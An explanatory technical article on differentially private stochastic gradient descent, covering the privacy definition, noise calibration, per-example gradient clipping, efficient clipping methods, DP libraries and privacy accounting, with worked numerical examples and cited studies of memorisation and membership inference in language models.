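# Differentially private stochastic gradient descent and its alternatives: how noise is calibrated and where it is added

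## What differential privacy promises and where a learning algorithm can add noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model so that the finished model reveals little about any one record in its training data. Training normally proceeds in many small steps. Each step computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, and uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. DP-SGD caps how much any single record can contribute to a step, then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size.

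Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, the guarantee behind DP-SGD, in 2006 for statistical databases. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), Song and colleagues brought it to gradient descent for linear classifiers in 2013, and Abadi and colleagues adapted the method to deep neural networks in 2016. Alternatives to DP-SGD provide the same kind of guarantee by adding noise elsewhere, for instance to the finished parameters or to the loss function that training minimises.

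### Why trained models leak

Training can leave particular records in a model's parameters, and people with access to the model can sometimes extract them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 200 books. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. The researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from it by prompting it with the book's first few words.

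A capable model can reproduce a predictable phrase without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that were not in the training data. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B produced the right ten-token continuation for unseen passages about 24% as often as for training passages, so roughly a quarter of such short "extractions" are not evidence of memorisation. The comparison can also reveal memorisation that nobody would notice in practice. For 50-token passages from books, a probability of reproduction as low as 10⁻²⁷ can be higher than predictability alone explains.

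A model can leak information about its training data without reproducing any text. In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data, which is damaging when presence is itself the secret, as in a dataset of cancer patients. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. (The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.) The average risk was therefore modest, but a few records may be much more exposed than the average, and a better attack may exist. Differential privacy is attractive because it bounds the leakage for every record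 and against every attack, including those not yet invented.

### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Such datasets are neighbours. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, which might be one statistic or all the parameters of a neural network. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

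P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so the inequality holds in both directions. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The guarantee does not depend on how the data arose or what an attacker already knows. M has to be random, because a deterministic procedure can satisfy the inequality only in trivial cases, such as always giving the same answer.

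The parameter ε limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, which is perfectly private but useless. The parameter δ adds a small allowance to that limit, and setting it to zero gives pure differential privacy. A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so in the worst case δn of a dataset's n records are exposed on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. When the common Gaussian method, described below, exceeds its stated ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds, so it does not fail in this catastrophic way.

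Differential privacy does not stop a model from revealing facts about people in general. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a drug raises blood pressure, anyone can apply that finding to a patient who takes the drug. They could make the same inference if that patient's record were missing from the data, so it is not a leak under the definition.

### What counts as one record

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a "record", so whoever trains the model has to decide. Suppose a company trains on private messages and one customer wrote 20 of them. With example-level protection, neighbouring datasets differ in one message. The guarantee then limits what the model reveals about any single message, but the customer may want to hide an illness that all 20 mention. With user-level protection, neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one customer wrote.

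An example-level guarantee implies a weaker user-level one. If each user contributes at most k examples, (ε, δ) per example becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) per user. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that for k = 20, an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ at the user level. Since e⁴⁰ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, this bound is too loose to be meaningful. They suggest a lower cap on each user's examples, or a training method that protects users directly. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that many algorithms and evaluations implicitly assume one record per user, in which case the two levels coincide. That assumption rarely holds for data that people generate over months.

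Text makes the protected unit harder to choose because it isn't naturally divided into records. *VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The data pipeline packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence might hold several documents or a fragment of one. A document could also enter the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats identical sequences as separate records. If seven identical sequences occurred, the conversion above would give ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009 for the text they share.

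The VaultGemma team tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorised text, whereas every non-private Gemma model showed some. The samples were drawn uniformly, so they consisted mostly of text that occurs once, which the guarantee protects most strongly. Later attacks on frequently repeated passages recovered some memorised text from VaultGemma, though less than from comparable models.

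*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, calls the user perhaps the most meaningful unit of protection for text, but adds that user-level protection still cannot prevent some secrets from leaking. When several people write about the same secret, it remains in the data after any one person's text is removed.

The guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets may differ. One convention adds or removes a record. Another, which VaultGemma used, replaces a record with a blank and gives much the same protection for a given ε. A third lets any record replace any other and is roughly twice as demanding. For example, if each record is a number between −1 and 1, removing one changes the total by at most 1, but swapping a −1 for a +1 changes it by 2. Two models with "ε = 2" can therefore have very different protection, and comparing them requires knowing both the unit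 and the convention. Such confusion is one reason the US standards institute, NIST, issued its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025.

### What ε = 1 and ε = 8 allow an attacker

An attacker knows everything about a dataset except whether it contains one person's record, and considers both possibilities equally likely. After seeing the output of M, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to multiply the old odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the record. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence can reach at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73.1% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

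The same bound limits the attacker's error rates. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give it in the form of a statistical test. If P_FP is the chance of wrongly declaring an absent record present and P_FN the chance of missing a record that is there, then

e^ε · P_FP + P_FN ≥ 1 − δ  and  P_FP + e^ε · P_FN ≥ 1 − δ.

The table applies these limits with δ = 0.

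| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | 2.7 times | 2,981 times |
| Highest confidence, starting from even odds | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| Highest confidence, starting from 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 74.9% |
| Most members an attack can catch at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| Most members an attack can catch at a 0.01% false-positive rate | 0.027% | 29.8% |

In theory, then, ε = 8 allows an attacker who starts at even odds to become almost certain. It protects better against an attacker who starts with only a vague suspicion. These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them. Ponomareva and colleagues report a large gap between the theoretical limit and measured leakage when attackers see only a finished model's predictions.

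They call ε ≤ 1 strong protection and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, but acknowledge that the second figure is a widely used but undocumented goal. It rests on attack experiments and on precedents such as Google's keyboard model for Spanish, which had ε = 8.9 per device. I would read "reasonable" as a judgement about the attacks people have tried, since the inequality itself guarantees little protection at that level.

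### Sensitivity and the two basic kinds of noise

The amount of noise a computation needs depends on how much one record can change its result. The sensitivity Δ of a function f is the largest distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′. This is a worst case over all possible datasets, so it doesn't depend on the data actually collected. A count has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing a person changes it by at most 1. A sum of incomes has infinite sensitivity, because one person's income could be arbitrarily large. The usual remedy is clipping. If every income is capped at 200,000, for example, the sum has sensitivity 200,000. Raising the cap reduces the downward bias from cutting off higher incomes, but requires more noise. The gradients of a neural network have the same problem as incomes, because they have no known upper limit.

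The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b) falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The scale b is

b = Δ / ε.

This choice works because moving from D to a neighbour shifts the centre of the distribution by at most Δ. The shift multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy.

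Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients wants to publish how many have diabetes, and the true number is 412. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the published figure lies within 6 of the truth 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the margin is 30. The noise does not depend on the number of patients, so the relative error shrinks as the count grows. This is the basic reason why the same privacy guarantee reduces accuracy less on large datasets.

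Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that the textbook method of drawing Laplace noise on a computer leaves gaps among the floating-point numbers it can produce, and an attacker can use those gaps to break the privacy guarantee with a few queries. Code can therefore fail to be private even if the formula in its documentation is correct.

The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise instead. In its classical form the standard deviation is

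s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε between 0 and 1,

where Δ now measures Euclidean length, the ordinary straight-line distance. Gaussian noise cannot give pure differential privacy: far out in the tails, the ratio of the two densities grows without limit, and δ has to cover those rare outcomes. For the hospital's count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a standard deviation of 10.6, nearly four times that of the Laplace noise.

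Some of that is waste. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the classical formula adds more noise than necessary, and they derived an exact condition. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2s − εs/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2s − εs/Δ) ≤ δ.

A computer can search for the smallest s that satisfies the exact condition. For the hospital, that is about 8.1, which cuts the variance by about 40%. The exact condition also holds for every ε, whereas the classical proof stops at 1, and machine learning often uses larger values. The classical formula can't be extended to large ε because its noise shrinks as 1/ε. Balle and Wang proved that for large ε the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly.

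Even with exact calibration, Laplace noise is smaller than Gaussian noise for a single count, but the reverse is true for long vectors. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, while Gaussian noise depends on the Euclidean length of the change. If one record can change each number in a vector of a million numbers by 0.001, the absolute changes add up to 1,000, but the Euclidean length is √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800 on every coordinate. The Gaussian mechanism needs 10.6 by the classical formula, the same as for the count.

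Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction. For a given amount of noise, the privacy guarantee therefore depends only on the Euclidean distance between the results from two neighbouring datasets, however that difference is spread over the coordinates. A gradient is a vector with one entry for each model parameter, so the mechanism requires only a limit on its Euclidean length.

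### Using the data more than once

Every further release from the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, procedures with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁), (ε₂, δ₂) and so on jointly satisfy differential privacy with the sum of the ε's and the sum of the δ's. For example, if the hospital answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, the total ε would be 50. Anyone could average the answers and reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.28, which nearly reveals the true count. When procedures work on separate parts of the data, so that each record enters only one of them, the overall ε and δ are just the largest of the individual values.

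Basic composition gives too loose a bound on privacy loss for training. Under it, an overall ε of 2 would leave only 0.00002 for each of VaultGemma's 100,000 steps. A privacy accountant, a procedure that tracks the combined privacy loss of many noisy steps, gives a much smaller total for the same steps.

Any computation that uses only a private output, without going back to the data, keeps the same ε and δ. The hospital may round its noisy count or replace a negative one with zero. An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by analysing the count, even with years of work and better computers. If the gradients in training are private, so are the parameters computed from them, every intermediate version of the model and every prediction on new inputs. It is easy to go back to the data by accident, for example by choosing the best of several versions of the model according to their accuracy on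 private records.

### Learning as minimisation

Most of the methods that follow treat learning as empirical risk minimisation. A loss function ℓ(θ; d) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on the record d, and training looks for the θ that minimises the average

L(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; d₁) + … + ℓ(θ; dₙ)],

often with a penalty such as (λ/2)·‖θ‖², which discourages large parameters. Excess risk is the amount by which a private model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss, and it is the standard measure of what privacy costs in accuracy.

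Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient g of the loss at the current parameters θ and moves them in the opposite direction, to θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. Computing g on the whole dataset is slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a randomly chosen batch of examples.

What anyone can prove about a private method depends on the shape of the loss.

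- A loss is *Lipschitz* if its gradient never exceeds some fixed length. A single record's pull on the parameters then has a known ceiling.
- It is *smooth* if the gradient changes gradually, so that a small move in the parameters changes the gradient by at most a fixed multiple of that move. A sharp corner, like the one in |x| at zero, violates this.
- It is *convex* if a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any low point is then as low as the loss ever gets.
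- It is *strongly convex* if it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, like a bowl. There is then exactly one minimum, and one record among many can shift it only a little.

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction, is the usual example of a method whose loss is Lipschitz, smooth and convex. These properties hold if every input vector has length at most 1, and adding the penalty above makes the loss strongly convex. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses and no known bound on the size of their gradients.

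The achievable accuracy depends on whether the loss is convex. For a model with p parameters trained on n records, Ponomareva and colleagues give the best possible excess risk on the training data as roughly √p/(εn) for convex Lipschitz losses and p/(ε²n²) for strongly convex ones. With 100 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No comparable guarantee exists for non-convex losses, so the evidence for private deep learning comes from experiments.

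### Where the noise can go

The methods below assume that a trusted party holds the raw data, trains the model and releases only the result. Noise can also be added to the data before training or to the model's predictions afterwards. Ponomareva and colleagues observe that adding noise to the data reduces accuracy most, while adding it to the predictions reduces accuracy least but allows only a limited number of predictions. Within the learning process, noise can be added in five places.

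DP-SGD adds noise to the *gradients*. It suits any model trained by gradient descent, because clipping the gradients limits sensitivity even when the loss function does not. Its drawbacks are that it adds noise at every step and must process each example's gradient separately.

Output perturbation trains the model as usual, then adds noise once to the final parameters. This requires a proof of how far one record can move those parameters, and such proofs exist mainly for convex losses. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss function and releases the parameters that minimise the altered loss. It also depends on convexity, and in its original form the guarantee holds only if the optimiser reaches the minimum.

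Other models are built from statistics or votes and need no gradients. A classifier that works from counts, for instance, can use noisy counts. In private voting, many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the label of a new example, and noise added to the tally hides any one record's influence on the winning label.

The last place to add noise is the *choice among candidates*. An analyst with a list of possible models or settings can pick one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each candidate's score on the private data. This method, called the exponential mechanism, works even when adding noise to the answer would make no sense, such as when the answer is the design of a network.

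## One step of DP-SGD: clip each gradient, sum, add noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave DP-SGD the form that most libraries still implement. Besides the learning rate η, it has three settings: the clipping threshold C, the noise multiplier σ and the sampling rate q. With n training examples, the expected batch size is B = qn. Training starts from random parameters θ₀ and runs for T steps, each consisting of five operations.

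1. Draw a batch, including each example independently with probability q.
2. For each example dᵢ in the batch, compute its own gradient, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ; dᵢ).
3. Clip it: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add noise and divide: g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ ḡᵢ + z], where each coordinate of z is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σC.
5. Update the parameters: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηg̃.

Line 3 leaves a gradient unchanged if its length is at most C and otherwise scales it down to length C, keeping its direction. One example can therefore change the sum by at most C, so the sum has sensitivity C. Line 4 is the Gaussian mechanism, with a noise standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity. A privacy accountant computes ε from σ, q and T. The value of C does not affect ε because the noise is proportional to C.

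The code can multiply g̃ by any learning rate or pass it to another optimiser, such as Adam, with no further loss of privacy, because neither step uses the data again. The bound requires each gradient to depend on only one example. Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, breaks this condition because it rescales each example using averages over the whole batch, so removing one example changes the gradients of the others.

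Ponomareva and colleagues point out that some papers use σ for the standard deviation of the noise, which is the noise multiplier times C, rather than for the multiplier alone. If C = 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise multiplier is 1, and anyone who enters 0.1 into an accountant will get an ε that is far too large.

### Origins

Noisy gradient descent is older than clipping. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) credits Williams and McSherry with the first study of it. In their 2013 work on linear classifiers, Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate did not need to clip, because they could scale the input vectors to length 1, and the gradient of a loss such as logistic loss cannot be longer than the input vector. Their batches did not overlap, so each example affected only one update.

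Bassily and colleagues instead drew one record at random from the whole dataset at each step and added Gaussian noise to its gradient. An observer who sees the update doesn't know which record produced it, so each step reveals less about any particular record. This let them run n² steps on a dataset of n records, or ten billion steps for 100,000 records. They made the noise proportional to the largest gradient norm that a Lipschitz loss allows. Their privacy proof holds even if the loss isn't convex, although their accuracy guarantee requires convexity.

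Abadi and colleagues used clipping to limit the size of each example's gradient, which neural networks do not limit on their own. They also used many examples per update, because non-convex training is less stable, and derived a tighter bound on the total privacy loss. They called the examples used for one noisy update a "lot" and the smaller group that fits in memory at once a "batch", but most later work calls the larger group the batch.

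### A step worked by hand

Take a model with two parameters and a batch of four examples, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum: (3.3, 3.2) | | Sum: (0.9, 1.0) |

After clipping, the top two examples have gradients of the same length, although one was originally five times as long as the other. The example with the shortest gradient now has relatively more influence.

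The noise has a standard deviation of σC = 1 in each coordinate. If the draw is (−1.2, 0.4), the noisy sum is (−0.3, 1.4), and dividing by 4 gives (−0.075, 0.35). The clipped average without noise was (0.225, 0.25), so the first parameter moves in the wrong direction. Noise of this size flips the sign of a clipped sum of 0.9 about 18% of the time. After the division by 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, about as large as each coordinate of the clipped average.

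With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the clipped sum is (900, 1,000). The noise still has a standard deviation of 1, because one example can change the sum by at most 1. Dividing by 4,000 gives the same average, (0.225, 0.25), and reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.00025.

Noise is a bigger problem in larger models than in this two-parameter example, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and the same noise level, that length would be about 31,600, while the sum of 4,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 4,000, even if they all point the same way. A single step would then be mostly noise, and training would have to rely on the noise partly cancelling over many steps.

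### Why clipping comes before summing

Suppose the code averaged the four raw gradients and then clipped the average to length 1. The average is (0.825, 0.8), with length 1.15, and clipping shrinks it to about (0.72, 0.70). Without the example whose gradient is (3, 4), and still dividing by 4, the average would be (0.075, −0.2), which is too short to clip. Removing that example therefore moves the result by 1.10. With per-example clipping, removing any example moves the average by at most C/4 = 0.25.

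A single gradient, if long enough, can reverse the direction of the clipped average and change it by as much as 2C, however many other examples are in the batch. *DataGuard* (2026), a hardware design for private training, gives the same figure for the sensitivity of per-batch clipping. A developer could still make the method private by scaling the noise to 2C, but larger batches would no longer reduce the noise needed in the average. For the batch of 4,000, that noise would need a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.00025, or 8,000 times as much.

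The mistake is easy to make because ordinary deep learning also clips gradients, usually after averaging, to keep training stable. Code that uses this standard clipping and then adds noise of σC/B looks like DP-SGD but has no comparable privacy guarantee. The error won't show up in the training curves either. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) warn in *JAX-Privacy* that a broken privacy mechanism tends to train smoothly and give better accuracy than a correct one.

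Clipping a combined gradient is correct when everything in it belongs to the same protected unit. To protect users rather than examples, for instance, training code can average each user's gradients, clip each average to C, and then sum over users.

### Noise on the sum or on each gradient

Standard DP-SGD adds noise once, to the sum of the clipped per-example gradients, but descriptions of it are often unclear about this. For example, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that DP-SGD adds noise to per-example gradients before aggregation, though their formula adds it to the sum.

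Adding independent noise with standard deviation σC to each of B gradients, rather than once to their sum, raises the standard deviation of the noise in the sum from σC to σC√B, because the variances add. With σC = 1, it rises from 1 to 2 in the batch of four and from 1 to 63 in the batch of 4,000. In the average over the batch of 4,000, it rises from 0.00025 to 0.016.

That extra noise removes the need for a trusted party. When noise is added to the sum, whoever computes the sum sees every raw gradient, which can reveal a good deal about the example behind it. If 4,000 phones each clip their gradients and add noise before sending anything, the server never receives a raw gradient. The noise has to increase by somewhat more than a factor of √B, however. The server can identify which phones replied, so the noise has to hide which gradient a phone sent, and two clipped gradients can differ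 by 2C rather than C. If a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the total, each phone can add less noise, σC/√B, and the total then carries the usual σC.

A similar error can occur on a single computer. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the code processes it in smaller groups and accumulates the clipped gradients, as Abadi and colleagues did. It should add noise once, after the last group. Adding it after each of 40 groups would multiply the noise in the sum by √40, or about 6.3, with no benefit to anyone who sees only the finished update. Splitting the model across devices is different because each device holds different coordinates. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel FSDP2 in Opacus* describes each device adding noise to its own share of the parameters, so every coordinate gets noise once.

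### Why per-example gradients are expensive

Ordinary training works backwards through the network, and at each layer one matrix multiplication produces the gradient already summed over the batch, so it never computes the gradient of a single example. DP-SGD needs the separate gradients, or at least their lengths. Storing them in full takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of trainable parameters. At four bytes per number, a model with a billion trainable parameters needs 4 GB per example, so a batch of 64 needs 256 GB for the gradients alone. Processing one example at a time avoids this but wastes most of a GPU's parallel capacity.

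Abadi and colleagues could compute per-example gradients efficiently for most layers, but not for the convolutional layers that image models rely on. In their experiments on colour photographs, they trained those layers on a public dataset and then kept them fixed.

Later methods clip without storing every example's full gradient, since the clipping factor depends only on the gradient's length. A first backward pass finds the lengths. The code then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), treating that factor as a constant, and a second backward pass computes the gradient of the total, which is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. Lee and Kifer used this method in 2020, but still formed each example's gradient one layer at a time. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that forming even one layer's gradients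 took too much memory for language models, whose input and output layers are very large. They found the lengths without forming these gradients and named the method ghost clipping.

The trick works because a linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Let a be the input vector for one example and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of b, so its length is ‖a‖ · ‖b‖. For a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (0.3, 0.4), the lengths are 3 and 0.5, so the six-entry gradient has length 1.5. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the length can be computed from the 4,096 numbers in the two vectors instead of the gradient's 4.2 million entries. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) extended the method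 to convolutional layers.

Ghost clipping computes the length of the whole gradient by adding the squared lengths from all layers and taking the square root, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes. This fails if two layers share weights, as the input and output layers of many language models do, because the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of one part from each layer. If both parts have length 1 and point the same way, the true length is 2, but ghost clipping computes √2, or about 1.41. The code would then clip too little, and the noise would be too small for the stated privacy guarantee.

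In text, every token passes through the same weights, so one example's gradient is a sum over its T tokens. Its squared length is

‖g‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(bₛ · bₜ),

where s and t both run over the tokens. Computing this requires two tables of T × T numbers. For short texts they are small, but at 4,096 tokens each table has 16.8 million entries, four times as many as the gradient of the 2,048 × 2,048 layer that ghost clipping was meant to avoid storing.

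Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length instead, by multiplying the matrices by a narrow random matrix. If the estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can be longer than C, so their privacy analysis requires slightly more noise (a multiplier of 4.35 instead of 4.07 in a run at ε = 0.7). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens. Peak memory for the largest layer fell by 39%, and accuracy on a question-answering test at ε = 2 was 61.31%, compared with 61.35% with exact clipping.

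### What current software does

Opacus, the main DP-SGD library for PyTorch, computes and stores per-example gradients by default. Yousefpour and colleagues (2021) preferred this approach because it needs only one backward pass. In 2024, PyTorch's developers began adding methods that save memory, including ghost clipping, which users can now select.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, measured the trade-off on the largest GPT-2 model they tested, using 1,024-token texts and one 80 GB GPU. They ran Opacus, ghost clipping, book-keeping and their own method, FlashDP. Book-keeping needs only one backward pass because it saves intermediate results (*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, 2025). FlashDP computes, measures and clips each gradient inside the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

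| Method | Memory, batch of 1 | Tokens per second, batch of 1 | Tokens per second, batch of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 24.8 GB | 5,800 | 7,600 |
| Opacus | 39.9 GB | 2,500 | out of memory |
| Ghost clipping | 21.7 GB | 2,700 | 5,000 |
| Book-keeping | 27.3 GB | 4,000 | 5,300 |
| FlashDP | 24.8 GB | 5,100 | 6,400 |

All the private runs clipped each layer's gradient separately, which is easier because the code can clip one layer before computing the length of the whole gradient. Clipping by layer also changes the sensitivity. If each of 100 layers has a threshold of 1, the whole gradient can have a length of up to √100 = 10, and the noise must be scaled to that maximum length.

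JAX-Privacy, the Google library used to train VaultGemma, does not use ghost clipping. McKenna and colleagues object that ghost clipping needs special code for each type of layer, usually takes two backward passes and is hard to verify. Their library computes per-example gradients in parallel for a small group of examples, clips and adds them, then moves on to the next group. The user sets the group size. The clipping function also provides its sensitivity, which helps keep the noise consistent with the threshold.

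They timed both libraries on one 12 GB consumer GPU, with models of about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. JAX-Privacy ran at 62–75% of the speed of non-private JAX for transformers (the architecture of most language models), 41–50% for convolutional networks and 80–100% for state-space models, another design for sequences. Opacus ran at 64% of the speed of non-private PyTorch for the small and medium transformers, but only 10–18% for convolutional networks. There is no Opacus result for the largest transformer or state-space model. These runs used Opacus's default settings, so they measure the slowdown from storing every gradient, not from ghost clipping.

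## Setting the noise level for a chosen privacy budget

Developers usually choose the noise multiplier σ after the other privacy settings. They first set the budget, ε and δ, and then the sampling rate q and the number of steps T, which depend on the batch size and the length of training. A privacy accountant can then compute ε for any trial value of σ. Because more noise always lowers ε, a binary search can find the smallest σ that keeps the whole run within budget. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, call this procedure standard calibration.

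The search for a noise level takes place before training and doesn't require access to the records. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because ordinary privacy accounting doesn't cover changes made to them in response to training results. Extra runs to tune other settings also count against the privacy budget.

The noise level needed for a given privacy budget depends heavily on the accountant. Abadi and colleagues gave an example of 100 passes over the data, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results of different calculations for this training run.

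| Calculation | ε |
|---|---|
| Exact, but with every record in every batch | 418 |
| Strong composition, with random sampling | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.94 |

### Privacy loss as a random variable

An attacker who sees the noisy sum from one step and knows the gradients of all the other records can subtract those gradients, divide by C and project the result onto the direction of the target's gradient. This gives a single number x with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The mean of x is 0 if the target was not in the batch and, in the worst case, 1 if it was.

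The privacy loss L is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the output with and without the record. For a record that is certain to be in the batch, it is

L = (2x − 1) / (2σ²).

L is random because x is. If the record was present, a positive value of L is evidence of that, while a negative value is misleading evidence that it was absent. With σ = 4, L then has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single step gives almost no information about whether the record was present.

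Losses from successive steps add up. If the record were in all 10,000 batches, the total loss L would have a mean of 312.5 and a standard deviation of 25. The smallest δ for a given ε is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) over the distribution of L. Only outcomes with a loss above ε contribute, so an accountant must compute the upper tail of that distribution. In this example, δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 418.

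### Why random batches strengthen the guarantee

When each record enters a batch only with probability q, the attacker doesn't know whether the target contributed to a given update at all. Suppose a step has pure differential privacy with parameter ε for the records in its batch, and some outcome has probability p without the target. With the target in the dataset, the probability is at most

(1 − q)·p + q·e^ε·p = [1 + q(e^ε − 1)]·p.

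For ε = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the largest possible change in the probability falls from a factor of 1.65 to 1.0065, so the effective ε is 0.0065 instead of 0.5. A non-zero δ is also multiplied by q. This effect, called amplification by subsampling, requires the batches to stay secret, because the full ε applies to any step where an attacker knows that the batch contained the target. It also requires the code to draw batches the way the calculation assumes, and code that shuffles the data into batches does not do this.

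For the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD, the loss from one step becomes

L = ln[1 − q + q·e^((2x−1)/(2σ²))].

At x = 5, for example, the loss is 0.28 without sampling and 0.003 with it. The benefit shrinks when σ is small, because an unusually revealing output can then make the exponential inside the bracket so large that the loss stays high even after multiplication by q.

### The moments accountant

Strong composition, the best general method before 2016, keeps only the ε and δ of each step. It therefore has to allow for any kind of noise with those two values, including kinds with worse tails than the Gaussian. Abadi and colleagues kept more information about the loss. For a range of positive numbers λ, their moments accountant computes the log moment

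K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

where E denotes the average over the noise and the sampling. The calculation covers both adding and removing the record and keeps the larger value. Log moments add across steps, even when each step depends on the outputs of earlier ones, so the total for T identical steps is at most T·K(λ).

The conversion to ε and δ uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a times its average with probability at most 1/a. Applied to e^(λL), it gives

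δ = exp(T·K(λ) − λε), or ε = [T·K(λ) + ln(1/δ)] / λ.

Any λ gives a valid guarantee, and the accountant uses the one that gives the smallest ε. In the example, the best whole-number λ is about 19. At λ = 19, the log moment of one step is roughly 0.00124, so 10,000 steps give 12.4. Adding ln(100,000) = 11.5 and dividing by 19 gives ε = 1.26.

With four times as many steps, the moments accountant gives 2.55 and strong composition gives 24.22. Doubling for a fourfold increase fits the general rule that Abadi and colleagues proved: for some constant c, it is enough to choose

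σ ≥ c·q·√(T·ln(1/δ)) / ε.

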